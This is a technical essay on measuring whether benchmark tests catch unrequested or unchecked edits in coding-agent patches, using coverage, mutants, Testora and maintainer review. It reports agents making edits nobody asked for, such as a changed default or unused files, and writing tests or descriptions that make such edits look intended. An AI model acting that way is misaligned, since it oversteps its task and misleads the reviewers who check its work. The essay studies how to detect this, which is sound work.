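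Even in CanItEdit, an unexecuted line may do something the instruction asked for. Suppose the task is to return a number's absolute value. The reference solution calls abs(x), a single line that runs for any input, while a model writes a separate branch for negative numbers. If all the test inputs are positive, the tests execute the whole reference solution but not the model's branch, even though the model's solution needs that branch to be correct.

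The scores differed by type of task. GPT-4 scored 0.05 on fixing errors, 0.08 on improving existing features and 0.31 on meeting new requirements. EditCoder-33b, which the researchers trained for editing, scored 0.02, 0.05 and 0.77. The uncertainty is large, but the pattern resembles the one in DeepSWE, where agents building new features left more unneeded code.

The absolute values of the scores are harder to interpret. A share can't be greater than 1, yet one small model scored 2.79. The table probably gives the scores as percentages, as it does the pass rates beside them, which would mean the tests missed well under 1% of GPT-4's changed lines. The appendix code also divides by every line in the diff, including unchanged ones, which makes the result smaller than the definition implies.

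The average also leaves out tasks that a model never solved, so a weak model's score covers only a few tasks. StarCoderBase-1b passed about 5% of the time with short instructions and had a perfect ExcessCode score of 0.00. A comparison between models should therefore use only tasks that all of them solved.

### Change coverage in SWT-Bench

*SWT-Bench* uses coverage to grade tests, not patches. An AI system reads an issue from SWE-bench and writes tests that reproduce the problem. The benchmark then measures how much of the developer patch these tests execute:

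change coverage = (r + a) ÷ (R + A)

Here R and A are the numbers of executable lines that the developer removed and added. The generated tests run r of the removed lines on the original code and a of the added lines on the patched code. A modified line counts as one removed line and one added line.

Counting modified lines twice makes little difference to the overall figure in the date example. The agent modified the first line of read_date and the three lines for two-digit years. The tests execute the old version of only the first of these four lines. Counting the old versions therefore adds 4 lines to the total and 1 to the executed lines, which changes coverage from 4 of 19 (21%) to 5 of 23 (22%). Without the new file, coverage drops from 4 of 7 (57%) to 5 of 11 (45%), because the unexecuted lines for two-digit years count twice.

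A second, much more important difference is that SWT-Bench treats a line as executable only if the project's original tests or the developer's new tests run it. This is a simple way to exclude comments and documentation, and it avoids penalizing a generated test for missing lines that the developers' tests also miss. But if the same rule were applied to an agent patch, it would exclude every line that the tests miss. In the date example, it would exclude the 15 unexecuted lines, so coverage would be 4 of 4, or 100%.

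SWT-Bench excludes a task from its coverage analysis if no test runs any of the changed lines, which happens in 1% of cases. Applied to agent patches, the same rule would exclude those in which the tests can detect the least. The static list in the second step avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what the tests run.

Researchers still use change coverage in 2026, again for the developer patch. *DPIAgent* (2026) reports the share of changed lines that the generated tests run and the share that they run but the existing tests don't. The second measure can also show what the fail-to-pass tests add to the coverage of an agent patch. In the date example, the fail-to-pass test runs only one line that the pass-to-pass tests don't, the line that returns None.

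*MULTI-SWT-BENCH* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to eight programming languages and tested several agents on 340 tasks. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, reproduced the issue in 65% of the tasks. In those tasks, its tests added coverage for 59% of the lines the developer had changed. The existing tests may have run some of the other lines, but a test can evidently distinguish fixed code from broken code without running the whole fix. This also applies to the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench, so even a correct fix may contain unexecuted lines.

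### How much of agents' code tests run in real projects

No one appears to have published touched-line coverage for agent patches on SWE-bench or a similar benchmark. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, write that these benchmarks don't measure whether tests exercise the code an agent introduces. The nearest studies measure other things. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), for example, compares the number of files, lines and functions changed by 1,083 accepted Claude Opus 4.6 patches with the number changed by the developer patches.

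SWE-ABS measures coverage only for the developer patch and related lines in the same function or class, so its coverage step doesn't check for gaps in functions that only the agent changed. Its stronger tests rejected about 20% of 11,041 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted.

Dipongkor and colleagues measured test coverage of agent-written lines outside benchmarks, using merged pull requests from five coding agents. They ran each project's full set of tests with a coverage tool and obtained results for 213 pull requests in Java and 1,664 in Python. They removed any test changes the agent had made, to see what the existing tests covered.

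The existing tests ran 61.5% of the executable lines that agents added in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the added lines. In most pull requests, the tests ran either almost all of the added lines or almost none, so an average describes few of them well.

Among Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agents' tests raised average coverage only from 24.8% to 34.5%. In more than three quarters of these pull requests, they didn't raise it. The agents had often added tests that ran other code instead of the lines they had just written.

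Even with the agents' own tests, coverage varied a lot by type of statement:

| Type of added line | Not executed in Python | Not executed in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Condition ("if") | 62.5% | 13.3% |
| Assignment | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| Return | 71.4% | 39.8% |
| Lines that handle errors | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| Lines that raise errors | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| Import | 58.4% | Not reported |

The Java figure for error handling comes from only 43 lines, but the Python figure comes from 1,356. Code that an agent writes to swallow an error belongs to this category, so it is among the changes that tests are least likely to run.

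The figure for imports suggests why coverage in Python was so low. Python runs most imports as soon as it loads a file, so if the tests missed more than half of the added import lines, they probably never loaded many of the files. Dipongkor and colleagues report that the tests executed none of the added lines in 54.2% of the changed Python files. Some of these files may be scripts that people run by hand, and some test suites may have stopped early because of a faulty set-up.

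SWE-bench Verified probably has higher coverage. Most of its tasks are bug fixes in large, mature projects, and each task includes tests that a developer wrote for the issue. *SWT-Bench* found that existing tests already run about 70% of the lines in the code that developers were about to patch. A randomly placed edit in that code would still have roughly a 30% chance of landing on a line those tests don't run. Agents don't choose lines at random, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

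Code changes made without agents can also have low coverage. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared pull requests with and without signs of agent involvement in the same Java projects. In the 95 projects they could build, they detected no difference in how much of the changed code the tests executed. They also cite Alves and Teixeira, who found higher coverage for pull requests written only by AI than for those written by people.

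All of these projects are public on GitHub, so the figures may not apply to companies' private code. The figures also come from full test suites, whereas SWE-bench runs only some of each project's tests. For the same patch, those tests can't execute more lines than a full run that includes them.

### What an unexecuted line can mean

A changed line that no test runs may be an unrequested edit, like the new cut-off for two-digit years. It may also be part of the request that the developer's tests don't cover, such as a separate branch in seaborn's PolyFit for missing values in x alone.

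Defensive code is harder to classify. Programmers often add checks for situations that should never occur, and tests rarely create those situations. A check that only raises a clearer error may be a sensible part of the fix, but one that hides an error can change what users see. Goel and colleagues found that only about one in nine of the unneeded blocks they probed were inert guards or duplicate checks, so one can't assume an unexecuted check is harmless.

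Measuring the developer patch the same way helps interpret the agent's coverage figure. In the date example, the tests run both lines of the developer patch, so its coverage is 100%, compared with 57% for the agent's changes to the same file. The tests cover the requested change, and the agent's unexecuted lines are all outside it. If the tests had run only half of the developer patch, the agent's figure would mostly reflect weak tests.

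The comparison favours the developer, because the same person usually wrote both the patch and its tests. An agent that fixes the bug in a different function, as Chen and Jiang found agents often do, may get lower coverage even if every line it wrote is necessary. The developer's patch may also contain unrequested edits. If no test runs them, they lower the baseline and make the agent's patch look better.

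Coverage percentages are unstable for small patches. A developer patch with two executable lines can only have a coverage of 0%, 50% or 100%, so it is better to also compare the number of unexecuted lines and look at which functions they are in. In the date example, the tests execute all of the developer's executable lines but miss 15 of the agent's, 12 of which are in a file that nothing uses.

### A report for each task

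A benchmark could publish a short coverage report next to each verdict. For the date example, it might look like this:

```text
Verdict: resolved

Touched-line coverage
  All code:              4 of 19 lines (21%)
  Without new files:     4 of 7 lines (57%)
  Developer patch:       2 of 2 lines (100%)

Lines that no task test ran
  read_date, two-digit years:     3 lines
  New file of helper functions:   12 lines, never loaded

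Lines that ran only on loading
  read_date, default for dayfirst: False -> True

Lines deleted without replacement: none
Changes to tests, documentation and configuration: none
```

A reader could then compare the listed changes with the issue, which is only about making read_date return None for empty text. The issue doesn't mention two-digit years, helper functions or the default for dayfirst, so all three changes are outside its scope. The verdict "resolved" doesn't show that they were made.

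Averaging these percentages over a whole benchmark would hide the split if the results cluster near 0% and 100%, as they did in the merged pull requests. It would be more informative to count the resolved patches that change at least one function in which the tests ran none of the agent's lines. Patches with no executable touched lines need a separate count because their coverage is undefined.

The report for the date example doesn't list the line that trims the "Z", although nobody requested that change either. Two of the pass-to-pass tests run the line, so it counts as covered.

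## Why an executed line can still hide a change

Touched-line coverage measures only reachability, the first of the four conditions for a test to fail. An agent could change the line that trims the "Z" so that it removes any other letter instead, and the tests would still run the line and pass.

Coverage gives only an upper limit on what the tests can detect, because tests may miss a change in a line they run and can only rarely detect one in a line they don't. In the read_date patch, the tests run 4 of the 19 touched lines but would detect the loss of only 2. Reverting the two-line fix makes the fail-to-pass test fail, but reverting the new default for dayfirst or the trimming line changes no test result.

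### Planting bugs in the agent's lines

Reverting a line compares it with only one alternative, the original code. Mutation testing compares it with more alternatives by creating mutants, each with one small bug in a touched line, and rerunning the tests on each mutant. The tests catch a mutant if any test that passed on the agent patch fails on the mutant.

Suppose the agent's fix checks whether text == "" and returns None, and the trimming line is text = text.removesuffix("Z"). The four executed lines then have these possible mutants, among others:

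| Line | Planted bug | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fix, condition | "==" becomes "!=" | Caught: every real date now gives None |
| Fix, return value | None becomes "" | Caught: the fail-to-pass test expects None |
| New default for dayfirst | True becomes False | Missed: no tested result depends on the default |
| Trimming the "Z" | "Z" becomes "X" | Missed: no test input ends in either letter |
| Trimming the "Z" | The line is gone | Missed: the text stays the same |
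| Trimming the "Z" | The line stores None in text | Caught: the next line raises an error |

The tests catch the last mutant only because they depend on the text getting past that line intact. They check nothing about the letter "Z". One caught mutant is therefore weak evidence that the tests check what a line is for, especially if the planted bug crashes the program.

Write m for the number of mutants in touched lines, c for the number in lines that the tests run, and k for the number that the tests catch. Then:

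k/m = (c/m) × (k/c)

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) used both k/m and k/c to grade tests in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They describe k/m as a measure of breadth and k/c as a measure of depth, or how thoroughly the tests exercise the code they run. If the mutants are spread evenly over the lines, c/m roughly equals touched-line coverage. Since k/m = c/m × k/c and k/c can't exceed 1, the share of caught mutants can't exceed c/m. If the only mutant of each line in the read_date patch is its reversal, this gives 2/19 = 4/19 × 2/4, or about 11% = 21% × 50%.

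Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them. A loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one, for example, stops at the same point whether it checks for "equal to 10" or "at least 10". Counting such equivalent mutants as misses makes the tests look weaker than they are, and no program can identify all of them. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that a mutant was equivalent if the project's full set of tests missed it. That was workable for comparing small selections of tests from the same project. For an agent patch, the same assumption would hide every gap in the tests, because every missed mutant would count as equivalent.

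### Mutants in needed and unneeded code

Goel and colleagues planted bugs, called mutants, in agent patches for SWE-bench Verified. Their tool, mutmut, found 96,790 possible mutants in the code blocks of 6,728 patches. Each mutant needs its own test run, so they tried only some. After they removed mutants that stopped the program from loading and tasks with faulty setups, 1,962 mutants in 271 tasks remained. In all of these tasks, the agent had edited both code and tests.

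| Tests | Caught in needed code (1,725 mutants) | Caught in unneeded code (237 mutants) | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task tests | 83.4% | 31.2% | 77.1% |
| Tests the agent added or edited | 73.2% | 31.2% | 68.1% |
| Old tests in the files the agent edited | Not reported | Not reported | 45.6% |

Part of the gap between 83.4% and 31.2% arises because the researchers had used the same task tests to sort the blocks into needed and unneeded. A mutant that only switches off an unneeded block has the same effect as reverting it, so it must survive. The 31.2% must come from bugs that do something worse than removing the block, like the trimming line that stores None.

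The sorting did not use the tests that agents wrote, and those tests show a similar gap. This suggests the difference is partly real, although agents' tests, like the task tests, tend to focus on the requested behaviour. The figure for unneeded code is less certain, because with 237 mutants chance alone could move it by about six percentage points either way.

The task tests also missed mutants in needed code, about 286 compared with about 163 in unneeded code. The count is higher because agents write much more needed code. One reason the tests miss mutants there is that a needed block can contain lines the tests would pass without, such as the new default and the trimming line in the read_date patch. Mutating the lines individually reveals them.

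The tests were worst at detecting changes to constants, such as numbers and fixed text. A new default, time limit or cut-off year is a change of this kind. The tests detected 66.3% of the mutants that changed a constant, compared with 88.5% of those that altered a condition. They also missed about a fifth of the mutants that deleted a statement.

These percentages are values of k/m, so they don't distinguish mutants that no test ran from mutants that the tests ran but didn't detect. Telling them apart would require coverage data for the same lines.

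The agents' own tests caught 102 of the 449 mutants that the task tests missed, including 22 in unneeded code. SWE-bench does not use the agents' tests. Using them would be risky, because an agent that makes an unrequested edit may write a test that passes only with the new behaviour. If the agent moved the cut-off for two-digit years and added a test that read_date("05/03/60") gives a date in 1960, that test would catch mutants of the new cut-off, but it would also fail on the correct original code.

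### What mutants added to SWE-bench Verified's tests

Yu and colleagues compared coverage and mutants directly while building SWE-ABS, their test-writing tool, which works in three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5, reads the issue, the developer patch and the developer's tests, and writes new tests. It then loosens any that depend on details of the developer patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
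2. A coverage tool lists the lines related to the developer patch that these tests don't run, and the model writes tests to reach them.
3. The model writes wrong versions of the developer patch that pass the existing tests, and then writes tests that reject the wrong versions and still accept the developer patch.

The mutants in the third step are more elaborate than those of an ordinary mutation tool. One task requires astropy, an astronomy library, to accept the word "NO" in a data file in any mix of upper and lower case. The model's mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but rejects "No". It passed the existing tests because they used only the first two spellings.

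Yu and colleagues count a task as strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. They measured the result after each step:

| Tests included | Strengthened tasks (of 500) | Average drop in resolve rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Initial new tests | 190 | 10.34 |
| Plus coverage-guided tests | 198 | 11.30 |
| Plus mutant-guided tests | 251 | 14.56 |

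Coverage added eight tasks and mutants added 53. This shows that many wrong patches remained after the tool had deliberately looked for unexecuted lines. The comparison may understate the value of coverage, because the initial tests already aimed at as many unusual cases as possible and may have left few lines for the coverage step to reach. There was also no version with mutants but without the coverage step.

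The task django-10973 shows how a patch can be wrong on a line that the tests run. In this task, Django must pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developer patch converts the password with str(). The only password in the original test is "secret", which is already text, so the conversion makes no difference. SWE-bench Verified had accepted 25 patches that omit the conversion and would fail on a password stored as a number. A mutant that removes str() from the developer patch has the same mistake.

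Those 25 patches lack part of the fix, and SWE-ABS is designed to find that sort of error. Its coverage step stays close to the developer's change. Its third step starts from the developer patch and discards mutants that a majority of three language models judge irrelevant to the issue. Under the voting instructions, a mutant is irrelevant if it changes a parameter's value and the issue doesn't specify the original value. In the date example, the filter would discard a mutant that reverses the default of dayfirst, since the issue is only about empty text.

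SWE-ABS therefore tightens the check on the requested fix much more than the check on extra edits. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the patches that the new tests rejected and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. They had no category for unrequested changes, though some of the logic errors may have been unrequested changes.

A similar tool for finding extra edits would have to plant its mutants in the agent's lines, wherever they are, and keep the mutants unrelated to the issue. The original program could supply the expected results for behaviour the issue doesn't mention, for example 3 May for read_date("05/03/2024").

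### The debate over coverage

Long before coding agents existed, researchers disagreed about how well coverage predicts whether tests will catch bugs. Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random selections of tests from five large Java programs and measured how much code each selection ran and how many mutants it caught. Selections with higher coverage generally caught more mutants, but they also contained more tests. Among selections of equal size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date and time library, controlling for size reduced the correlation from at least 0.80 to almost zero.

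In HSQLDB, a database program, test selections with higher coverage caught a smaller share of the mutants they ran (correlation −0.35). According to the researchers, these selections contained tests that run a lot of code but catch few mutants in it. They concluded that low coverage can reveal poorly tested code, but high coverage doesn't show that the tests are effective.

At the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion. It compared the complete test suites of many open-source projects and found that the share of statements a suite runs is a better predictor of how many mutants it catches than more complex kinds of coverage are. The two studies address different questions, since the other one compares selections of tests within a program, while this one compares whole projects, whose coverage differs much more.

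Holmes and Gopinath, who had taken opposite sides, later wrote a reply together with Chen and other colleagues. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020) argues that fixing the number of tests is misleading, because developers don't write tests to reach a certain number. It also distorts the statistics when the outcome is whether a selection of tests finds a particular bug. If 90% of the selections find it, the correlation can't exceed about 0.58, even when the underlying relationship is perfect.

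They then simulated a developer choosing tests for 231 real bugs in Java programs. The best strategy was to pick tests that run new lines until no more could be reached, then pick tests that catch new mutants. They also took sets of tests that found a bug and removed as many tests as they could without lowering coverage. The smaller sets ran the same code but were much less likely to find the bug. When the researchers instead kept the number of caught mutants constant, most of the smaller sets still found the bug.

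This experiment matters most for agent patches because it holds coverage constant and still finds a large difference in detection. The disagreement over correlations matters less because it concerns which of several test suites is better, and a SWE-bench task has only one.

Assertions are a likely reason for the difference. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) cites Zhang and Mesbah's finding that test effectiveness correlates strongly with the number of assertions and with assertion coverage, roughly the share of the code whose results the assertions depend on. Chen and colleagues point out that some developers' tests only check that the program doesn't crash.

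In the extreme case, tests run a function but would still pass if someone emptied it, and researchers call such a function pseudo-tested. For example, no test failed when Vera-Pérez and colleagues replaced the isEmpty function with a fixed answer. The kind of test probably matters too. A unit test calls one small part of a program and usually checks its result, whereas a system test may run thousands of lines and compare a single output. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) criticizes an earlier study, which favoured coverage, for not separating unit tests from system tests.

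Coverage can also mislead when language models write the tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examines about 100,000 tests that 11 models wrote for 318 Java functions, each with a buggy and a corrected version. When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage was useful for comparing one model with another, but was little help in predicting which of a single model's test suites would find more bugs. When they worked from the buggy code, coverage was not a reliable guide for either comparison. A model that writes tests by reading an agent's patch faces the same problem as the models given buggy code, because it may treat an unrequested edit as the intended behaviour. Its tests could run every line of read_date and still expect 05/03/2024 to mean 5 March.

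### Three labels for a touched line

Coverage and mutants together sort an agent's lines into three groups. The read_date patch has lines in all of them:

| Label | Rule | Lines in the read_date patch |
|---|---|---|
| Not executed | No task test runs the line | 15: two-digit years (3), unused file (12) |
| Executed but unchecked | A task test runs the line, but the tests miss at least one mutant that changes its behaviour | 2: default for dayfirst, trimming the "Z" |
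| Checked | The tests catch every mutant tried, apart from equivalent ones | 2: the fix |

The rule for counting a line as "checked" has to be strict. If one caught mutant were enough, the trimming line would count as checked, because a test fails when the line stores None. The mutants should also include one that reverses the agent's change, which is often the most informative mutant when the change is a new default or constant. A deleted line can't be mutated, but one can restore it and see whether a test fails.

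The label still depends on which mutants the tool tries. Suppose the agent had written the fix's condition as text.strip() == "", so that read_date also returns None for text containing only spaces. The original code raised an error for such text, and the issue doesn't mention it. Reversing the condition or reverting the whole fix would make tests fail. Only a mutant that removes strip() would survive and expose the extra behaviour. If the tool didn't try that mutant, it would count the line as checked.

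A line that a test checks can also be an unrequested edit. The new separator in write_date would be an example if the developer had made the same change and updated its test.

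## Deciding whether an untested edit was asked for

Suppose the user only asked for read_date("") to return None, but the agent also makes read_date accept week dates such as "2024-W10-2" (Tuesday of the tenth week of 2024). The original code raised an error for that input. The new code correctly returns 5 March 2024, and thorough tests catch every mutant of the new lines. Every line of the feature would then count as "checked", even though the user didn't ask for it.

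### Why better tests can't settle it

More tests of week dates wouldn't show that the feature was unrequested, because the feature works and the tests would all pass. Only a test that expects the old error would fail, and whether that test is correct depends on the request.

Suppose one user asks for code to return None on empty text, and another asks for that and for week-date support. The agent gives both users the same patch, which includes both changes, and the same tests produce the same results. Only the second user asked for week-date support. A rule that uses only test results must give both users the same answer about whether that edit was requested, so it is wrong for one of them, however many tests there are.

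One could write different tests for each user. The first user's tests could require everything except empty text to work exactly as before, including the errors, and so would reject the week dates. But these tests would only enforce a decision about scope that someone had already made by reading the request and working out which behaviour should not change.

It isn't always obvious whether a user asked for an edit. For example, a user who wants a function to return None for empty text may or may not want the same for text containing only spaces. Tests that preserve all other old behaviour would reject a patch that returns None for spaces, even though the user might welcome it. These tests also can't reject an edit that doesn't change behaviour, such as adding an unused file or rewriting a comment.

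*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a patch follows the prompt and passes the tests but breaks a rule that experts know and nobody has written down. Two patches can also produce the same expected output while following different policies. Once the team records the rule and links a test to it, they can reject later patches that make the same mistake.

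Tests can also make a requested edit look unnecessary. In the seaborn task, this would have happened to code for handling missing values in x alone, which was requested in the issue.

The developer patch can't replace the request as the standard for judging an edit either. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of work on software that runs AI models for users, points out that another correct solution may change more or less code without being worse.

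### Does a harmless extra matter?

Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment does almost no harm, so it hardly matters whether anyone asked for it. But an unrequested edit to working code causes at least two problems, even if it breaks nothing.

Someone has to review the extra code. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that reviewers prefer small, focused changes and take longer to review larger ones. Reviewers can't safely skip the unneeded blocks, because most of those in the study changed what the program did.

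After a release, users may also come to rely on the new behaviour by passing week dates to read_date. The maintainers then have to keep a feature that nobody chose to support working through later changes, or break those users' programs by removing it.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences that pass existing tests cause problems later. They removed the bodies of functions from existing projects and had agents write new ones. They kept only versions that passed all the pass-to-pass tests but did not yet fix the benchmark issue. An agent then tried to fix that issue twice, once starting from the agent-written functions and once from the human originals.

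Agents did worse on the agent-written code than on the human code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the successful attempt was on the human code 64.3% of the time.

A language model looked for the cause of failure in 262 cases where only the attempt on human code succeeded and the agent's functions differed from the originals in more than style. In 85.9% of these cases, the difference was still there after the second change. In 20.6%, the model traced the failing test to the difference, so a change that the earlier tests had missed seems to have caused the later failure. One such difference was an extra check that rejected inputs the original function accepted. Most of the other failures had unrelated causes. The differences arose while the agents were doing requested work, so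 the study shows that undetected changes can do harm later, but it doesn't measure the harm from unrequested features.

### Comparing behaviour with the stated purpose

If tests can't supply the request, a tool can read it separately. Pradel (2025), in *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, describes Testora, which compares a pull request's effects with its stated purpose:

1. It sets aside pull requests that change only tests or documentation, and those that change more than three source files.
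2. A language model writes up to 40 short programs that use the changed functions. Half cover normal use and half cover unusual inputs.
3. Testora runs each program on the code before and after the change, and compares the outputs. It repeats the runs to remove random differences.
4. For each remaining difference, a language model reads the pull request's title, description, discussion and code. It then answers five questions: whether the difference is noteworthy, whether it is random, whether the program uses only public functions, whether the inputs are valid, and whether the difference matches the developer's intent.

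Testora reports a difference as unintended only if all five answers support that. In one case, a pull request to the scientific library scipy was meant to make the function differential_entropy work with more types of array. For the same 14 numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it. The pull request's description did not call for a different result, and the developers had merged the change without noticing the difference.

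Testora found 30 pull requests with unintended changes across four Python libraries. Nineteen introduced a bug and 11 accidentally fixed one. Pradel reported the 13 bugs that were still in the latest code, and the developers confirmed 10 and fixed 8.

The accidental fixes show why whether an edit was intended should be judged separately from whether it is harmful. One pull request was meant to speed up grouping in the data library pandas, but it also removed an error that occurred when the data contained None. The description didn't mention this improvement. A maintainer might keep such a change once someone has pointed it out.

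Pradel also labelled 164 differences by hand, of which 25 were unintended. Testora caught 60% of these, and 58% of its warnings were right, or about 15 correct warnings and 11 false alarms. When the model had to answer only whether the difference was intended, it caught 91%, but just 24% of its warnings were right. The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

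To check coding agents, Testora's model would have to read the purpose of a change from the user's issue instead of the pull request, which the agent may have written itself. If the agent's description includes "adds support for week dates", the feature will look intended even if the user didn't ask for it.

### Finding more differences to judge

Testora can judge only the differences it finds, and in a trial on 525 pull requests it found differences in just 100. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) presents a tool that reaches more of the changed code. If the change is in an internal function, the tool traces the calls back to a public function that a test can use and gives the language model instructions for calling it. After the first tests, it marks the changed lines that have not run and prompts the model for tests that reach them. It stops when every changed line has run or coverage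 no longer improves.

On 439 pull requests, DiffTestGen's tests ran an average of 92.7% of the changed lines and exposed differences in 350 pull requests. Testora's tests, generated with the same language model, ran 77.1% of the changed lines and exposed differences in 251. Asking Testora for five times as many tests raised its total only to 277, so information about how to reach the changed code mattered more than the number of tests.

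The developers wanted most of these differences, and DiffTestGen has no new method for telling which ones. Hu and colleagues ran Testora's classifier on the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference. The classifier flagged seven, and five of those contained real bugs. The researchers checked only those seven by hand, so the classifier may have missed bugs in the other 63.

DiffTestGen therefore runs more of the changed code but is no better at judging whether a change was requested. It would be more likely than Testora to run the new code for two-digit years in read_date, but it would still depend on the classifier to identify the new cut-off as unrequested. Neither tool would find a difference in the unused file.

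### What maintainers object to

A person reading the whole patch can see an unused file. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review patches this way for a note published in March 2026. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks on GitHub, as they would real pull requests, without being told which patches came from AI.

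The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still not have merged roughly half of the agent patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments.

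For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't fix the issue properly, or the fix has bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch changes unrelated code and causes something to break.
- Code quality: the code is too long, for example, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

Only "breaks other code" covers unrelated changes, and only if they cause damage. A maintainer who rejected the patch because of the week dates would have had to label that a code quality problem. METR also removed leftover debugging files before the review and asked the maintainers to ignore the usual requirements for tests. Both decisions were fair to the agents, but the first kept the maintainers from seeing one kind of unrequested edit. The note is good evidence that passing patches often aren't ready to merge, but it can't be used to count how many maintainers rejected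 a patch because it went beyond the request.

Patel and colleagues use a scope label, "extra edits", in their comparison of agent-written and human-written functions. It applies when the agent wrote the requested functions correctly but also changed other functions or files unnecessarily. It doesn't cover new imports and helper functions that the requested code uses, or extra changes that the human version also contains.

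The label for extra edits is easier to apply there than in SWE-bench, because the instructions named the functions the agent had to write. However, the language model that sorted the patches chose one main label for each, and any difference in behaviour took priority over extra edits. A patch that returned the wrong type of value and also rewrote an unrelated file would be labelled for the return value, with the extra edits at most in a secondary list. Patel and colleagues don't report how often the label applied, and a count of main labels would underestimate how many patches had extra edits.

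*Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), a small pilot study, gives scope its own score. It counts the expected changes an agent makes and omits, its extra edits, and its changes to protected parts of the project. A separate review assesses whether the patch works, so a patch can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

This approach requires someone to list in advance what the agent should change, and the list's level of detail affects the score. In the date task, the new default for dayfirst is within bounds if the list names only the file that contains read_date, but it is an extra edit if the list names the check for empty text.

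### Letting the model audit its own patch

Goel and colleagues tried a cheaper form of review, in which a model judges its own patch. They showed each model the issue and its finished patch, asked it to justify every change, and removed the changes it couldn't justify. If the original model was unavailable, they used a closely related one. The trial covered 6,345 patches with 13,729 code blocks.

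The researchers scored the removals by their broader definition of "needed", which also covers untested code that changes behaviour in the same way as the developer patch. Of the 1,238 blocks the models removed, 65.7% were unneeded. The models removed only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks and left 1,478 in place. Of the patches the researchers regraded, 98.2% still passed.

The models' choices suggest that they could partly tell which edits were in scope. Among blocks that no task test needed, they removed 40.5% of those whose new behaviour was absent from the developer's program, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behaviour. They still kept most of the first group. A model reviewing its own patch may repeat the judgement it made when writing it, for example that week dates were a good idea.

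### Pruning with tests

The other trial used tests to decide which blocks to remove. In real use, nobody has the fail-to-pass tests yet, because no developer has fixed the bug. Goel and colleagues therefore used the agent's own tests and the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests. They again reverted one block at a time, but if all the tests passed, they left the block out and went on to the next block of the smaller patch. They never removed the last remaining block.

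This was possible for 2,495 patches for which the agent's tests could run separately and passed reliably. Pruning removed 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, nearly twice the share that the models found in their own patches. But only 46.3% of the 863 blocks it removed were unneeded, so it also removed about 463 needed ones. Only 89.1% of the patches still resolved their task after pruning.

The 89.1% figure understates the damage because it includes 1,468 patches with only one code block, which the procedure could not remove. The roughly 272 patches that stopped working must therefore be among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could change.

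In most of the wrong removals, neither the existing tests nor the agent's tests covered what the removed code did. Suppose the user wants read_date to return None when a caller passes either empty text or None. The agent writes a separate block for each case but tests only empty text. When the procedure reverts the block that handles None, every available test still passes, so the procedure leaves it out. The developer's fail-to-pass test later calls read_date(None) and fails.

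If the tests give the same results with and without a block of code, they can't show which version the user wanted. They can miss the loss of a requested edit as well as the addition of an unrequested one. Choosing the shorter version is a guess that the block was unwanted, and in this trial that guess was wrong more often than it was right.

An agent's own tests can also keep unrequested code in a patch. If the agent writes tests for the week dates it added, reverting that feature makes those tests fail, so pruning keeps it. In a simulation on nearly all the patches, the agents' tests kept 617 of 2,717 unneeded blocks.

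Using only the pass-to-pass tests was worse. 37.2% of the removals were right, and 80.7% of the patches still met the researchers' stricter standard, which also checks behaviour. Those tests already pass on the original code with the bug in it, so the procedure can often remove part of the fix without making them fail.

The researchers also looked at blocks that both the model and the tests would have removed. On the 2,344 patches with results from both trials, 67.7% of these removals were right and 98.3% of the patches survived. Using the model as well as the tests made pruning much safer, but the combination found only 27.1% of the unneeded blocks.

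### Choosing a check

These checks work on different kinds of evidence, so an edit that one of them misses may be easy for another to find.

| Check | Where the request comes in | What it can find | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testora | A model reads the pull request | Changed results from public functions | Edits with no visible effect, and patches to more than three source files | 12.3 minutes and $0.003 per pull request |
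| DiffTestGen with Testora's classifier | A model reads the pull request | The same, in more of the changed code | The same kinds of edit | 15.9 minutes and $0.041, before classification |
| Review by a maintainer | A person reads the issue | Any edit, including comments and unused files | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | An expert's time |
| List of expected changes | A person applies it in advance | Edits outside the list | Extra edits inside a listed file or function | Writing a list for each task |
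| Self-audit | The model reads the issue | Any edit the model can't justify | About two thirds of unneeded code | One model review per patch, and 1.8% of regraded patches broken |
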